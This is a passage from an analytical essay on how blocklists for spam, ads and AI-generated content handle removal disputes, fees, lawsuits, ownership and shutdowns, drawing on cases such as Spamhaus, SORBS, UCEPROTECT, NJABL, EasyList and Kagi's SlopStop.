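Rik van Riel's Passive Spam Block List (PSBL) lists an address that sends mail to a spam trap, unless its software recognises the message as harmless or the address as a known mail server. Anyone can then remove the address through a web form, and it disappears from the DNS servers within half an hour.

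Spammers could use the form too. Van Riel answers that a legitimate user only has to clear one mail server from one or two lists, while a spammer would have to clear many machines from thousands of lists. Most listed machines are home computers with malware, whose owners don't know the computers are sending mail. According to PSBL, people request removal for fewer than 1 per cent of the addresses. The other entries expire if the address sends no more mail to a trap for a few weeks.

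The policy doesn't seem to have ruined the list. According to PSBL's *News*, by July 2008 the list had held steady at around a million addresses for two years. On one tester's mail in 2007, it caught 41 per cent of the spam over 90 days and wrongly matched less than 1 per cent of the legitimate mail. The best lists caught more spam, but that error rate is respectable for a list that nobody checks by hand.

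Most of the failures were mundane. In August 2004 van Riel found that his spam filter had caught several emails about PSBL over the previous two weeks, a problem Lewis and Sergeant later warned about. In 2011 a database fault made removals fail, and van Riel then removed every address people had emailed him about during the fault.

An AI list would struggle to copy PSBL because a person has to do the relisting. Suppose 1,000 content farms each request removal once a week. The maintainers would have to recheck about 140 sites a day, but the five volunteers in the earlier example can manage only 20. Lewis and Sergeant suggest increasingly long lockouts for people who abuse the system. If a site has to wait one week after its first failed request, then two, four, eight and so on, it can make only six requests in the first year. The load falls to about 16 a day, which the volunteers could handle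 if they did nothing else.

### Review by the maintainer

Spamhaus is much stricter with its main list of spam sources. The owner of a listed address can't apply for removal directly. According to Spamhaus, the procedure is as follows:

1. The owner reads the listing page to find out what the problem is, and fixes it permanently.
2. The owner explains the repair to the abuse desk of their internet provider.
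3. If the provider agrees that the problem is over, it sends Spamhaus a removal request.
4. Spamhaus decides. It charges nothing, and it warns that anyone who offers to arrange a removal for money is running a scam.

When a spammer has a dedicated server, a proper repair includes disconnecting the machine and deleting the customer's DNS records. Outsiders can check much of this themselves. Once Spamhaus agrees, the correction spreads quickly because Spamhaus rebuilds the list every five minutes.

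Lewis and Sergeant advise most maintainers against restricting who may request a removal, because checking people's credentials takes too much effort. Spamhaus has a reasonable motive for requiring the request to come from the provider, since the provider can close a spammer's account and the spammer can't be relied on to do so. But a small business with a slow or indifferent provider may stay on the list after it has fixed everything, and it can't appeal to anyone outside Spamhaus.

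### Paying to get off

SORBS, which had by far the highest error rate in the university test described earlier, asked some people for a donation before processing their removal. In a 2009 thread on a network operators' mailing list, which includes Gilmore (2009), one participant said this sounded like a ransom. The defence was that the money went to a registered charity, that nobody at SORBS received any of it, and that it only bought faster processing. An address that was still sending spam stayed on the list.

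RFC 6471 rules out both parts of that defence. Lewis and Sergeant forbid lists from requiring fees or donations, whether for removal or for faster handling. They write that charging the people on a list comes "perilously close" to extortion, and that even unjustified accusations of extortion damage the reputation of blocklists in general. They recommend that mail operators avoid any list that charges for removal. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) puts that advice at the top.

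UCEPROTECT, a list run anonymously from Germany, kept charging for removal. It lists individual addresses, and also ranges and entire networks when enough of their addresses have sent spam. Osali (2016), in *listed in UCEProtect level 3 blacklist*, complained that UCEPROTECT had listed an entire network because of about 0.2 per cent of its addresses. On a network of 65,536 addresses, that would mean listing more than 65,000 addresses because of spam from 131 others. To be removed, the network could pay roughly 500 euros or wait a week, provided that its addresses sent no more spam in the meantime.

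European network operators argued about UCEPROTECT's charges in a thread that began with *UCEPROTECT DNSBL possibly abusive practice and RIPEStat Blacklist entries widget* (Bukauskas, 2021). Vittorio Bertola, who worked for a software company, said that listing providers on very weak criteria and then asking for money looked a lot like extortion, though he had no objection to listing negligent ones. Esa Laitinen replied that nobody had to pay, because entries expired free of charge seven days after the problem ended. Another participant pointed out that UCEPROTECT also sold exemptions for individual addresses, at 25 Swiss francs for a month or 90 for two years, which had the same effect as removal.

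Laitinen made a better argument in a related thread from RIPE (2021), a forum for network operators. He asked whether selling innocent neighbours a way out is worse than offering them none, if the maintainer is going to list them anyway. For the neighbour, a paid way out is clearly better than none. But as Cynthia Revström argued in the same thread, the fee also changes the maintainer's incentives, because a maintainer who sells exemptions earns more by listing more innocent people.

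To test the system, Bukauskas started to buy an exemption and closed the browser tab at the payment page. He reported that UCEPROTECT then listed his home address for "payment attempts with invalid credit cards", although he had not entered any card details. Laitinen withdrew his defence of the list.

### Arguing in public

Lewis and Sergeant accept public discussion of a listing but also want a private way to dispute it. UCEPROTECT illustrates the need for one. To make fun of people who threatened legal action, it published its correspondence with them, and Bertola described one of these posts as a sexist attack on a woman who had complained. A small firm that has to explain how hackers got into its mail server will probably also prefer to do so privately.

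APEWS, an anonymous email blocklist that appeared in January 2007, accepted no removal requests and sent people to public newsgroups instead. Within eight months, the list contained about 42 per cent of all possible internet addresses, and the newsgroups had received more than 2,000 messages about removals. The people who answered those messages had no connection to APEWS and could not change the list.

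EasyList's forum works much better because the editors who answer can also change the rules, and because the evidence is easy to check. If a reader reports a missing menu, an editor can load the page with and without the rule. If the menu comes back when the rule is off, the rule is wrong. The reader doesn't have to prove anything about the website's owner or how the page was made.

Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by open discussion. They keep a list of frequently discussed sources, with ratings such as "generally reliable" and "generally unreliable". A source normally gets an entry after two substantial discussions, or after one formal request for comment. An editor who wants to change a rating must persuade the others, usually by linking to published evidence such as corrections and reports by other news organisations. The publisher has no special right to be heard, but anyone can read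 the discussion and reopen it when there is new evidence.

The technology site CNET lost its good rating in this way. In January 2023 journalists at Futurism reported that CNET had been publishing financial articles written by an AI tool. CNET reviewed 77 of these articles and corrected 41. Wikipedia's editors didn't simply condemn the whole site. By early 2024 they had divided it into three periods:

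- Before October 2020, they rated CNET generally reliable.
- From October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it, to October 2022, they had no consensus.
- From November 2022, when it began using the AI tool, they rated it generally unreliable.

Blocklist maintainers could usefully copy this. What CNET published in 2022 is no reason to avoid a CNET review from 2015, but a domain blocklist removes both. The case was also unusually easy because CNET admitted that a machine had written the articles and anybody could check the errors, so the editors never had to work out a text's origin from its style.

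| Procedure | Who has to act | What settles the dispute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal on request (PSBL) | Anyone | The request itself | Relies on catching repeat offenders |
| Automatic expiry (PSBL, UCEPROTECT) | Nobody | A period without new offences | Innocent people have to wait too |
| Maintainer's review (Spamhaus) | The owner, then the internet provider | An account of the repair | No outside appeal |
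| Payment (UCEPROTECT) | The owner | The fee | Rewards the maintainer for listing too much |
| Public forum (EasyList) | Whoever notices the error | Loading the page without the rule | Somebody has to notice |
| Community discussion (Wikipedia) | The editor who wants a change | Consensus about published evidence | Slow, and of little use to obscure sites |

### Taking a maintainer to court

The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), which ran the list that Rand and Vixie had started, was so sure of its right to publish that it put up a web page called "How to Sue Us". The email marketer Yesmail, the web host Media3 and the polling company Harris Interactive all sued it in 2000. In January 2001, a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order MAPS to remove Media3's addresses from the list while that case continued. None of the three suits seems to have produced a final ruling that such a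 list was unlawful.

In the best-known case, e360, a marketing company that David Linhardt ran from Illinois, sued Spamhaus in 2006 for defamation and interference with its business after Spamhaus listed it as a spammer. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, objected that the court had no jurisdiction over it, but later withdrew its answer and stopped defending the case. The court therefore ruled for e360 by default and awarded it $11,715,000. Of this, $9,250,000 was Linhardt's own estimate of the value of lost work from prospective customers, according to a later ruling, *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*.

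Spamhaus then decided to contest the case after all. In 2007 an appeals court upheld the default judgment but threw out the damages and the injunction, because Linhardt's affidavit alone did not establish the loss with reasonable certainty, according to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007).

e360 now had a chance to prove its losses. After repeatedly missing deadlines, it named 16 new witnesses and raised its claim to about $135 million. The trial judge excluded the witnesses and the increase. A week before the trial, e360 submitted a new estimate of $122 million, and in its closing argument it asked for $30 million, according to CircleID (2010). The judge awarded $27,002.

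In September 2011 the appeals court reduced even that to $3, one dollar for each of the three claims. Judge Hamilton explained in his opinion, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), that e360 had calculated the $27,000 from lost revenue when it should have used lost profit. During the hearing, Judge Richard Posner told e360's lawyer that a "fly-by-night" company could not just come to court and say it had lost $130 million, according to Balasubramani's *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus*.

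The way blocklists work made the damages harder to prove. Hamilton noted that Spamhaus had not blocked any mail itself. It gave its list away without recording who used it, so its staff were unlikely to know how many of e360's messages its subscribers had rejected. Someone who publishes a blocklist as a text file on GitHub would also be unlikely to know how much it had blocked.

But the $3 award makes the case look like a stronger precedent for maintainers than it is. The courts never decided whether e360 was a spammer or whether Spamhaus had the right to list it, because the default judgment had already settled liability. e360 also asked the judge to have Spamhaus's domain name taken away, but he refused because he thought it too drastic. The dispute lasted five years, and a Chicago law firm represented Spamhaus in the appeals free of charge. An unpaid volunteer would probably have deleted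 the entry long before the dispute ended. e360 itself went bankrupt in 2008 and blamed its legal bills.

### Protection for filters in the United States

CircleID thought Spamhaus had a good defence under Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act, but that procedural complications obscured it. The section protects companies that give people the technical means to block material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

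In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied this to security software. Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed a program that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's software classed the program as adware and blocked it. The court held that the law protected Kaspersky, even though Zango argued that its program was harmless. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a company could use the same protection to block a competitor.

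The Ninth Circuit dealt with that possibility in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began to flag products from Enigma, another security software company, as "potentially unwanted programs". Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes did so to harm a rival. The court ruled that the law did not protect Malwarebytes if this was true, since a product is not "objectionable" merely because it competes.

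Most volunteers who list AI content don't compete with the sites they list, so the *Enigma* exception shouldn't affect them. It could affect a stock photo company that maintained a list of AI image sites, or a musician who listed AI-generated acts in the same genre.

A second ruling in the same dispute may matter more to them. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit considered whether Malwarebytes' descriptions of Enigma's software were factual claims, which can be false, or opinions. It held that "malicious" and "threat" were factual claims when a security company used them about a rival's product, but that "potentially unwanted" was too subjective to be one. By the same reasoning, "low-quality" is an opinion, while "AI-generated" is a factual claim about how a work was made. A maintainer therefore takes a bigger legal risk by publishing the label "AI-generated" than "low-quality", although "AI-generated"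 sounds more neutral.

### Germany and the copyright notice

In Germany, the publisher Axel Springer has spent more than a decade fighting Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus. In April 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that offering an ad blocker was not unfair competition, because users decided whether to install it and publishers could shut out visitors who did. The court also overturned a Cologne ruling against Eyeo's practice of charging some companies to let their advertisements through.

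Axel Springer then tried copyright law, arguing that the code of its web pages was a computer program and that Adblock Plus unlawfully altered it in the reader's browser. Courts in Hamburg rejected the argument in 2022 and 2023. On 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice partly set aside the 2023 decision and sent the case back, because the Hamburg court had not established clearly enough what the copyright covered and whether the ad blocker interfered with it.

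If Axel Springer eventually wins, hiding rules will be at the greatest risk, because they change how a publisher's own page appears. A search blocklist should be safer from the sites it lists, because uBlacklist alters Google's results page, and that page's code belongs to Google. A DNSBL doesn't alter any page.

Copyright law has already forced at least one entry off a volunteer list. The volunteers removed functionalclam.com, the domain in Admiral's 2017 notice to EasyList, so nobody had to test Admiral's legal argument in court.

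A programmer called paulgb responded with *BarbBlock*, a list of companies that use legal threats to get off other lists. In the project's description, paulgb maintains that such copyright notices are invalid but can frighten small open-source projects into complying. The first entry was functionalclam.com. paulgb asks people who propose another domain for a link to the notice, or for a message from the hosting company confirming that it received one. He or she also promises to contest any notice against BarbBlock and to list companies only for making such threats.

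BarbBlock is close to the "spite listings" that Lewis and Sergeant accept as long as the maintainer is open about them. Its criterion is also easy to check, since it depends only on whether a company sent the threat. But paulgb acknowledges that the list will deter companies only if enough people install it. It also doesn't help the volunteer who receives the next notice.

### A lawsuit over the label "AI-generated"

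No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether a blocklist wrongly labelled someone's work as AI-generated. If an author sues, the result may depend on which side has the burden of proof, because neither is likely to have conclusive evidence.

In the United States, the author would usually have to prove that the label was false. In England, the author would have to show serious harm, but a maintainer who defended the label as true would then have to prove it. A detector score of 95 per cent might not be enough, especially if the detector has a record of misjudging similar writers. A maintainer who wrote that the article "shows signs of AI writing" and listed the signs would be in a stronger position, because readers could judge the evidence.

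England is a realistic place for such a case. In 2014 two Californian email marketers, Craig Ames and Rob McGee, sued Spamhaus there. Spamhaus tried and failed to have the claims thrown out early, so it had to keep defending itself until the two men eventually dropped the case and paid Spamhaus's costs.

### How can an author prove that a person wrote something?

The owner of a mail server can show that it has stopped sending spam. Spam arrives at other people's machines, so if none reaches the spam traps for a few weeks, the blocklist's maintainer has independent evidence that the problem is over, regardless of who caused it or whether the owner is honest.

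Writing happens in private, and the finished text looks the same whether its author typed it or pasted it from a chatbot. Waiting doesn't help an author who writes like a chatbot, because each new article will look like another offence.

Many word processors record a document's revision history. A history with false starts, deleted paragraphs and several days of work is decent evidence that a person wrote the article, particularly if an outside service recorded the dates. But a person can retype a chatbot's article, and an AI agent can write in stages and revise as it goes. Maintainers could make faking harder by choosing the articles to check themselves, at random. If a publisher has prepared convincing histories for only 20 of its 200 articles, the chance that five randomly chosen articles all have one is about 1 in 160,000. A determined publisher could still have software fake a history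 for every article from the start. Many honest authors also have no history to show, because they deleted their drafts or used a program that doesn't record one.

Some cameras and editing programs attach signed provenance records to a file, often called Content Credentials, showing which device or program made it and what happened to it afterwards. These can help photographers dispute a listing, though someone could get a camera's record for an AI-generated picture by photographing it on a screen. They help writers much less, because a signature on an article can prove who signed it and when, but not who or what wrote it. Most human work has no such record, so a missing one is not evidence that a work was machine-generated.

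**A second detector's result** is the easiest evidence to obtain, and its value depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose a maintainer receives 100 appeals, 20 from human authors and 80 from slop publishers, and removes every entry that a second detector classes as human-written. Suppose also that this detector normally misses 10 per cent of AI-generated text.

| Situation | Human authors who win (of 20) | Slop publishers who win (of 80) |
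|---|---|---|
| The second detector wrongly flags 1% of these authors | 20 | 8 |
| It wrongly flags 60%, because their style fools both detectors | 8 | 8 |
| The same, and publishers revise their text until half of it passes | 8 | 40 |

In the first case, the second detector clears nearly all the human authors who were wrongly listed. In the last, five out of six successful appeals come from slop publishers, and 12 human authors stay on the list. A maintainer can't easily tell which case applies, because that would require knowing who wrote the disputed articles.

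An author could write a supervised sample of a few hundred words during a video call, and the maintainer could run the detector on it. If the detector flags that text too, its flags on the author's other articles are very weak evidence. This doesn't prove that the author wrote those articles, but it removes the main evidence against the author. The older articles discussed earlier serve the same purpose, but someone who started writing in 2024 doesn't have any. The drawback is that an hour-long call would take a volunteer as much time as four ordinary reviews.

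Authors therefore have a much better chance of discrediting the evidence against them than of proving that they wrote the text. Discrediting the detector's verdict is enough if the maintainer has to justify the listing, but authors can still lose if the maintainer requires them to prove their innocence.

SlopStop's rules don't specify which of these applies. Kagi reviews a result again after a "not AI slop" report, but it doesn't tell authors what evidence it would accept or where to send drafts, or promise that a different person will do the second review. The person who filed the report sees only the outcome, "AI slop" or "Not AI slop", in their settings. Authors who don't use Kagi may never learn of the flag, and would presumably have to open an account to report a mistake.

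Kagi's 80 per cent threshold for demoting a domain gives some sites a good defence. Suppose a site has 200 pages, and an independent web archive holds copies of 50 of them from before ChatGPT's release. Those 50 pages are almost certainly human-written. Even if AI wrote the other 150, they would make up 75 per cent of the site, which is too low for Kagi to demote the domain under its usual rule. Kagi would still have to check that the old pages weren't left over from a previous owner. The defence doesn't work for new sites or single images.

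Maintainers could avoid much of this difficulty by listing sites for something the owner can fix, such as the undisclosed use of AI that NewsGuard looks for. An owner can add a clear disclosure, and anyone can check that it is there, much as anyone could test whether an administrator had closed a mail relay. This remedy only helps people who did use AI, because a human author on the list would have to disclose AI use that never happened.

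## Who controls the lists, and what happens when they change hands or close?

Anyone can start a blocklist or copy most existing ones. But most people use whatever list came with their software, so a few maintainers and the companies that choose the default settings decide most of what gets blocked.

### Many lists, few defaults

More than 700 public email blocklists existed when Lewis and Sergeant wrote their guidelines, yet SpamAssassin turns on lists from only five providers. Ad blocking is even more concentrated. Walls, Kilmer and colleagues report in *Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements* that EasyList was used by both Adblock Plus and AdBlock, the second most popular ad blocker in 2015, and that few people wrote their own rules. The 27 people who edited EasyList over nine years therefore had far more influence than people whose lists no company installs by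 default. DuckDuckGo gave laylavish the same kind of influence over image searches.

Spamhaus, a private group, has used its position to put pressure on other organisations. Its lists protected about 650 million email users in 2006, and it had 38 employees in 2013. In June 2007 it asked nic.at, the registry for Austria's .at domains, to suspend some domains that criminals were using to imitate banks. The registry argued that this would break Austrian law and demanded proof that the owners had registered under false identities. Spamhaus pressed it to act without that proof by listing nic.at's own mail server for several days, under a policy against knowingly supporting spammers for profit. Subscribers to the list then rejected mail from the registry, although it had sent no spam. All of the domains eventually went offline.

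In August 2010 Spamhaus listed some addresses belonging to Google Docs, which spammers were exploiting. Spamhaus removed the listing after Google quickly fixed the problem, a response that a volunteer maintaining a blocklist in a text file could hardly have expected.

The Abusive Hosts Blocking List (AHBL), a smaller email list, used similar tactics. It blocked Spain's largest internet provider, Telefónica, for more than six months because of spam from its network. It also listed GoDaddy's hosting service for keeping a customer who had tried to sue the AHBL. Mail operators who thought this unreasonable could drop the AHBL without losing much protection, but dropping Spamhaus would have let in much more spam. The threat of losing subscribers therefore has the least effect on the most powerful maintainers.

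Blocklist operators probably have less power over email than they used to. *Status of dnsbl.sorbs.net* (2024) notes that most blocklists no longer determine on their own whether a message reaches the inbox. Large mailbox providers presumably see enough mail to judge senders themselves. A bad listing therefore does less harm, but a sender blocked by a provider has to deal with that provider's private criteria, which may be harder to find out than a blocklist's.

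### Paying for an exception

Acceptable Ads, the exception list that Eyeo turns on by default in Adblock Plus, began with nine filters in October 2011. By 28 April 2015 it had 5,936, and Eyeo was adding or changing an average of 11.4 filters every 1.5 days.

A company that wanted an exception first had to show Eyeo that its ads met the programme's criteria, which banned animation, sound and ads in the middle of a text, and required clear labels. The company and Eyeo then signed a private agreement, which sometimes included a fee. Eyeo asked for public comments on a forum only after it had added the exception.

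Google, Microsoft and Amazon paid undisclosed amounts. Eyeo defended the fees by saying that they kept the programme running, smaller sites paid nothing, and everyone had to meet the same criteria. Under terms it later published, a company pays only if the exception brings it more than 10 million additional ad views a month, and the fee is normally 30 per cent of the additional revenue. At the average price of $1.21 per thousand ads mentioned earlier, 10 million views would be worth $12,100, and Eyeo would receive $3,630 of that. Eyeo says about 90 per cent of participants pay nothing. A committee with members from the advertising industry and users' groups has set the criteria since 2017.

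The growth from nine filters to 5,936 exaggerates how many companies benefited. One revision in June 2013 added 1,262 filters for Google's search ads alone, many of them for national versions of the same site. However, a single exception for an advertising network applies wherever that network's ads appear. The list named only 6.3 per cent of the 5,000 most popular websites, but when Walls and colleagues visited all 5,000, at least one exception matched on 59 per cent of them.

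Five broad types of exception also allowed ads on about 2.7 million parked domains, which are registered addresses that usually contain only ads. The criteria covered the ads, not the value of the page, so an AI content farm with unobtrusive, well-labelled ads could presumably have met them too.

Eyeo earns more when it lets more ads through, but it would lose users if those ads annoyed them. Users can also turn Acceptable Ads off, although many may not know it is on. UCEPROTECT also sold exemptions, but from its own email list, while Eyeo sells exemptions from rules that EasyList's volunteers wrote. If those volunteers blocked fewer ads, Eyeo's exemptions would be worth less. The German courts eventually allowed Eyeo to charge for exemptions, but a volunteer may still dislike a company selling exemptions from rules they wrote for free.

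### When an email list closes

Mail servers keep querying a blocklist long after it closes, because administrators rarely check their settings while mail is arriving. If the closed list starts returning "listed" for every address, those servers reject all incoming mail.

The AHBL's operators gave notice of changes in 2014 and shut down its email lists on 1 January 2015, after which lookups began to return a listing for every address on the internet. A single wildcard entry such as `*.bad.example.com` is enough to cause this. Maintainers sometimes do it deliberately, because queries cost them money and administrators have no reason to stop querying a closed list that always returns "not listed". Administrators notice quickly when all their mail disappears, but the people whose messages bounce have done nothing wrong, and most have never heard of the list.

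The operators of NJABL, the cautious list in the 2008 university test, closed it much more gently. By 1 March 2013 they had emptied it, so every lookup returned "not listed". By 29 April they had pointed its name servers at addresses that no real machine uses. Mail servers that still queried NJABL then got no reply, which might delay mail but would not cause them to reject it.

The registration for NJABL's domain was due to expire in January 2019. In January 2024 a domain squatter acquired it and set up a wildcard DNS record, so servers whose administrators had never removed NJABL began to reject all incoming mail, almost 11 years after the list had closed. Renewing the domain for that whole period might have cost about $110.

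Subscribers could have protected themselves too. A genuine listing returns a code that begins with 127, but a squatter's wildcard usually returns the address of an ordinary web server. A mail server that accepted only codes beginning with 127 would have ignored the squatter's answers. Levine's safety check for lists that match everything would also have revealed the problem.

A blocklist kept as a text file on a website is safer to shut down, because a browser that can't download a new version can keep using the old one. But a stranger who takes over the file's address can send new rules to every subscriber.

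### The sale and closure of SORBS

SORBS changed hands twice before it closed. Michelle Sullivan founded it in Australia in 2001 and ran it on equipment belonging to the university where she worked. When it eventually became too much for the university, the software company GFI took it over, then passed it to the security company Proofpoint. According to Red Sky Alliance's *SORBS Shut Down*, which retells a report by The Register, over 200,000 organisations used its data.

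Proofpoint shut SORBS down on 5 June 2024, citing only "various factors impacting the service's sustainability". Sullivan (2024), in *sorbs is gone*, thanked the company for keeping the list going for 13 years and said she was losing her job at the end of the month. Restoring the data would have been technically easy, according to Red Sky Alliance, but the running costs were too high for one person.

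Heise online's *Blocked out* reports that spammers were interested in what remained of SORBS, particularly its domain. With it, they could have blocked or cleared anyone's mail at every server that still queried SORBS. Sullivan wrote that the domain would instead go to dedicated "decommissioning" servers. This was a sensible precaution after what happened to NJABL, but it works only as long as somebody keeps renewing the registration.

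Red Sky Alliance praises SORBS for its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with its performance in the 2008 test, although SORBS may have improved later. The praise for its record-keeping is more convincing, because staff discussed listings with the people affected and archived the discussions for years. The maintainer of a new list can copy addresses from an old one in minutes, but can't tell why each address is there without those records.

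The security company Data443 offered former SORBS users a free replacement, a limited and slightly delayed version of the data it sells. Many spammers use an address only briefly, so even a short delay could make such a list much less useful.

Of the four lists in the 2008 test, NJABL and SORBS have closed. SpamCop belongs to the network equipment company Cisco, and Spamhaus charges its larger users through its commercial partner. Four lists are too few to prove that money keeps a list running, and a corporate owner can stop paying for a list, as happened with SORBS.

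### The flood against Spamhaus

In March 2013 Spamhaus added CyberBunker, a Dutch hosting company that accepted almost any customer, to its blocklist. Shortly afterwards attackers flooded Spamhaus with traffic that peaked at 300 gigabits per second, three times the largest attack publicly recorded until then.

The attackers got most of this traffic from other people's machines. They sent short queries to DNS servers around the world and forged the return address, so the much longer responses went to Spamhaus. If a 60-byte query triggers a 3,000-byte response, an attacker who can send 6 gigabits per second can direct 300 at the target. The owners of those DNS servers had left them set up to answer queries from anyone, much as administrators in the 1990s had left their mail relays open.

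Spamhaus survived with help from other companies, including Cloudflare, which it hired to spread the traffic over data centres in many countries. If 20 data centres shared 300 gigabits per second equally, for example, each would handle 15. The attackers then targeted the companies that connect Cloudflare to the rest of the internet, and the attack lasted more than a week. Large mail operators had some protection because they can download Spamhaus's data and look addresses up on their own servers. A Dutch court later convicted CyberBunker's owner, Sven Olaf Kamphuis, for his part in the attack.

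A volunteer could not have paid for such a defence. A list on GitHub gets similar protection for free, since an attacker would have to overwhelm GitHub, but the list's maintainer depends on Microsoft, which owns GitHub. popcar, for instance, uses GitHub to publish a blocklist that includes Microsoft's MSN, apparently without objection from the company.

### Chrome's limits on filter lists

Maintainers also depend on browser companies. Ad blockers on Chrome used to run their own code to decide whether to block each request. Google changed this with Manifest V3, a new set of requirements for extensions, and finished the transition in 2025. Ad blockers now give Chrome their filtering rules in a fixed format, and Chrome checks requests against them. Google argues that this is safer because extensions no longer need to see every request a browser makes. But developers can use only the kinds of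 rules Google supports, and Google earns most of its money from advertising.

Chrome guarantees each extension room for 30,000 rules packaged with it, and all extensions share room for another 300,000. EasyList had about 40,000 blocking rules in 2018. That exceeds the guarantee, but the rules fit if other extensions have left enough shared space.

The number of rules matters less for lists of AI websites, because a single Chrome rule can name thousands of domains. Updates are a bigger obstacle, because a developer can change packaged rules only by publishing a new version of the extension. An extension can also add rules after installation, within a separate limit, but its developer has to build that feature.

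The full version of uBlock Origin no longer runs on Chrome. At launch, its replacement, uBlock Origin Lite, let users choose only from built-in lists, which shut out volunteer lists such as laylavish's. People could still use the uBlacklist version of that list, because uBlacklist removes search results after the page has loaded and doesn't need to block requests. They could also switch to Firefox, which still runs the full uBlock Origin. A maintainer who publishes in several formats is therefore less exposed to one browser company's decisions.

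### OpenSlopware and its copies

Maintainers can also come under personal pressure. OpenSlopware listed open-source projects that include AI features or whose developers use AI to write or review code. Its creator published it on Codeberg, a non-profit alternative to GitHub. *Collaborative project to document AI-contaminated FOSS*, a forum post that reproduces the beginning of a news article, reports that supporters of AI harassed the creator, who then deleted the list and a Bluesky account. A surviving copy, *Open Slopware*, confirms that the original is no longer available but gives no reason. The report of harassment is plausible but relies on that one article.

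The original list was deleted, but a group called Small-Hack maintains the surviving copy and has offered to contribute its changes if the original returns. One related project publishes similar data in a format that other software can read, and another lists packages in the programming language Rust so that developers' tools can reject them automatically.

The dispute over what belongs on the list has also continued in the copies. Small-Hack defines slop as anything generated by AI, whether or not a person has checked it. Its list includes Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, as well as a password service listed because of an AI-generated avatar. It suggests the BSD operating systems as a possible alternative to Linux, although one of them, FreeBSD, is also on the list. Most entries link to evidence, and some also name the last version from before the developers began using AI. Naming a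 version is more precise than condemning the whole project, but people who stay on an old version miss later security fixes.

Participants in the forum thread *Ethical-foss open slopware* looked at another such list, which called the file-copying tool rsync "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote most of it on a programmer's instructions. The evidence was one proposed change to rsync's tests that involved the AI tool Claude Code. rsync dates from 1996, so people almost certainly wrote most of it.

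A user of the discussion site Lemmy, TMP_NKcYUEoM7kXg4qYe, made a more important objection, about the password manager KeePassXC. Its developers review every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and encourage contributors to disclose their use of AI. If maintainers list projects because of such disclosures, other developers have a reason not to disclose, and the list will increasingly penalise developers who are honest about using AI.

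Both the volunteers who maintain a list and the volunteer developers whose software appears on it can become targets. The creator of OpenSlopware wanted people to shun the use of AI in open-source software, and Small-Hack asks its readers not to use the list to harass developers. Sharing the maintenance among several people may help, since critics then have no single person to wear down.

In July 2026, Codeberg's members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to ban vibe-coded projects (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026, *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*). About half of the active members took part, so roughly 1,000 people could vote. A hand-written blocklist can stay on Codeberg, but a volunteer who has AI write most of a browser extension for the list may have to host the extension elsewhere.

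In *Codeberg Divides*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) accepts Codeberg's right to ban projects that consist "mostly" of AI-generated code, but above all he wants a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral. He argues that a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse in those respects than a corporation. He also could not reliably say how much of his own recent code AI had written. Codeberg's moderators will have the same difficulty judging projects that list maintainers have judging mixed websites.

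### Who owns a report?

When someone reports a site to popcar on GitHub, anyone can read the report and copy the resulting list. Reports to Kagi become the company's training data. In its announcement of SlopStop, Kagi did not state who owns the reports or on what terms others may use them.

People who report sites have very little legal control over the resulting list. In the United States, nobody can hold copyright in the fact that a site publishes AI-generated text, and clicking a button to report it adds nothing creative that copyright could protect. The European Union also protects databases as a whole, but the right goes to whoever invested in assembling the database, which would normally be the company. In practice, whoever has the only complete copy controls the list.

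In the 1990s, music fans typed CD track titles into a database called CDDB. The company that acquired it, later called Gracenote, restricted which programs could use the data. Volunteers could start a replacement, freedb, because the licence on older copies allowed redistribution. Others founded MusicBrainz, which Ammit now uses to check artists. Kagi's users have no redistributable copy to fall back on if Kagi closes SlopStop, sells the data or changes its criteria.

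Kagi could publish the data, as it already does with the sites in Small Web, its project for promoting personal websites. It may have good reasons to withhold some of it, since operators of content farms could look up which of their domains to replace, and people who filed reports might not want to be named. Publishing the confirmed domains a few weeks late, without names, would avoid most of these problems and still let outsiders check the decisions.

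### Many lists or a few?

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argued in *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019) that social media should work more like email, with open standards and competing filters that people choose. In 2020 a group at Stanford led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", independent services that would filter or label what the big platforms show. Bluesky's labelers put much of this into practice. Lewis and Sergeant defend email blocklists on similar grounds.

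Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, was sympathetic to middleware but asked in 2021 who would pay for it, since each service would have to review much of the same material. The earlier estimate of volunteers' time shows how much work could be duplicated. Suppose 170 new AI sites appear every day and each team of volunteers can check 20. Ten teams that all start with the most visited sites would check the same 20, but they could check all 170 if they divided the sites among themselves.

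But repeating the work helps when the teams make different mistakes. Suppose each of three lists catches 60 per cent of slop sites and wrongly includes 2 per cent of human-written ones, and a subscriber hides a site only if at least two of the lists include it.

| What the subscriber relies on | Slop sites hidden | Human-written sites wrongly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 60% | 2% |
| Two of three independent lists | 65% | 0.1% |
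| Two of three lists that all copy the same source | 60% | 2% |

The 2008 email test suggests this can work. An operator who acted on a SORBS listing only when Spamhaus or SpamCop agreed would have avoided about nine in ten of SORBS's false positives. But not all lists are independent. NJABL and SORBS both took their lists of home internet connections from an older project, Dynablock, and Spamhaus used some of NJABL's data. AI lists whose maintainers copy one another or use the same detector will also share mistakes, and a subscriber could treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

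The argument for a few professional lists is that they can work faster and are more likely to survive. Paid staff confirmed phishing sites much faster than PhishTank's volunteers, and Spamhaus could hire help against an attack that would have overwhelmed most volunteers. A professional organisation should also find it easier to answer complaints within a few days. Accountability is less certain, because a company may answer mainly to the people who pay it. Eyeo took money from advertisers, and Proofpoint closed SORBS without giving its users a clear reason.

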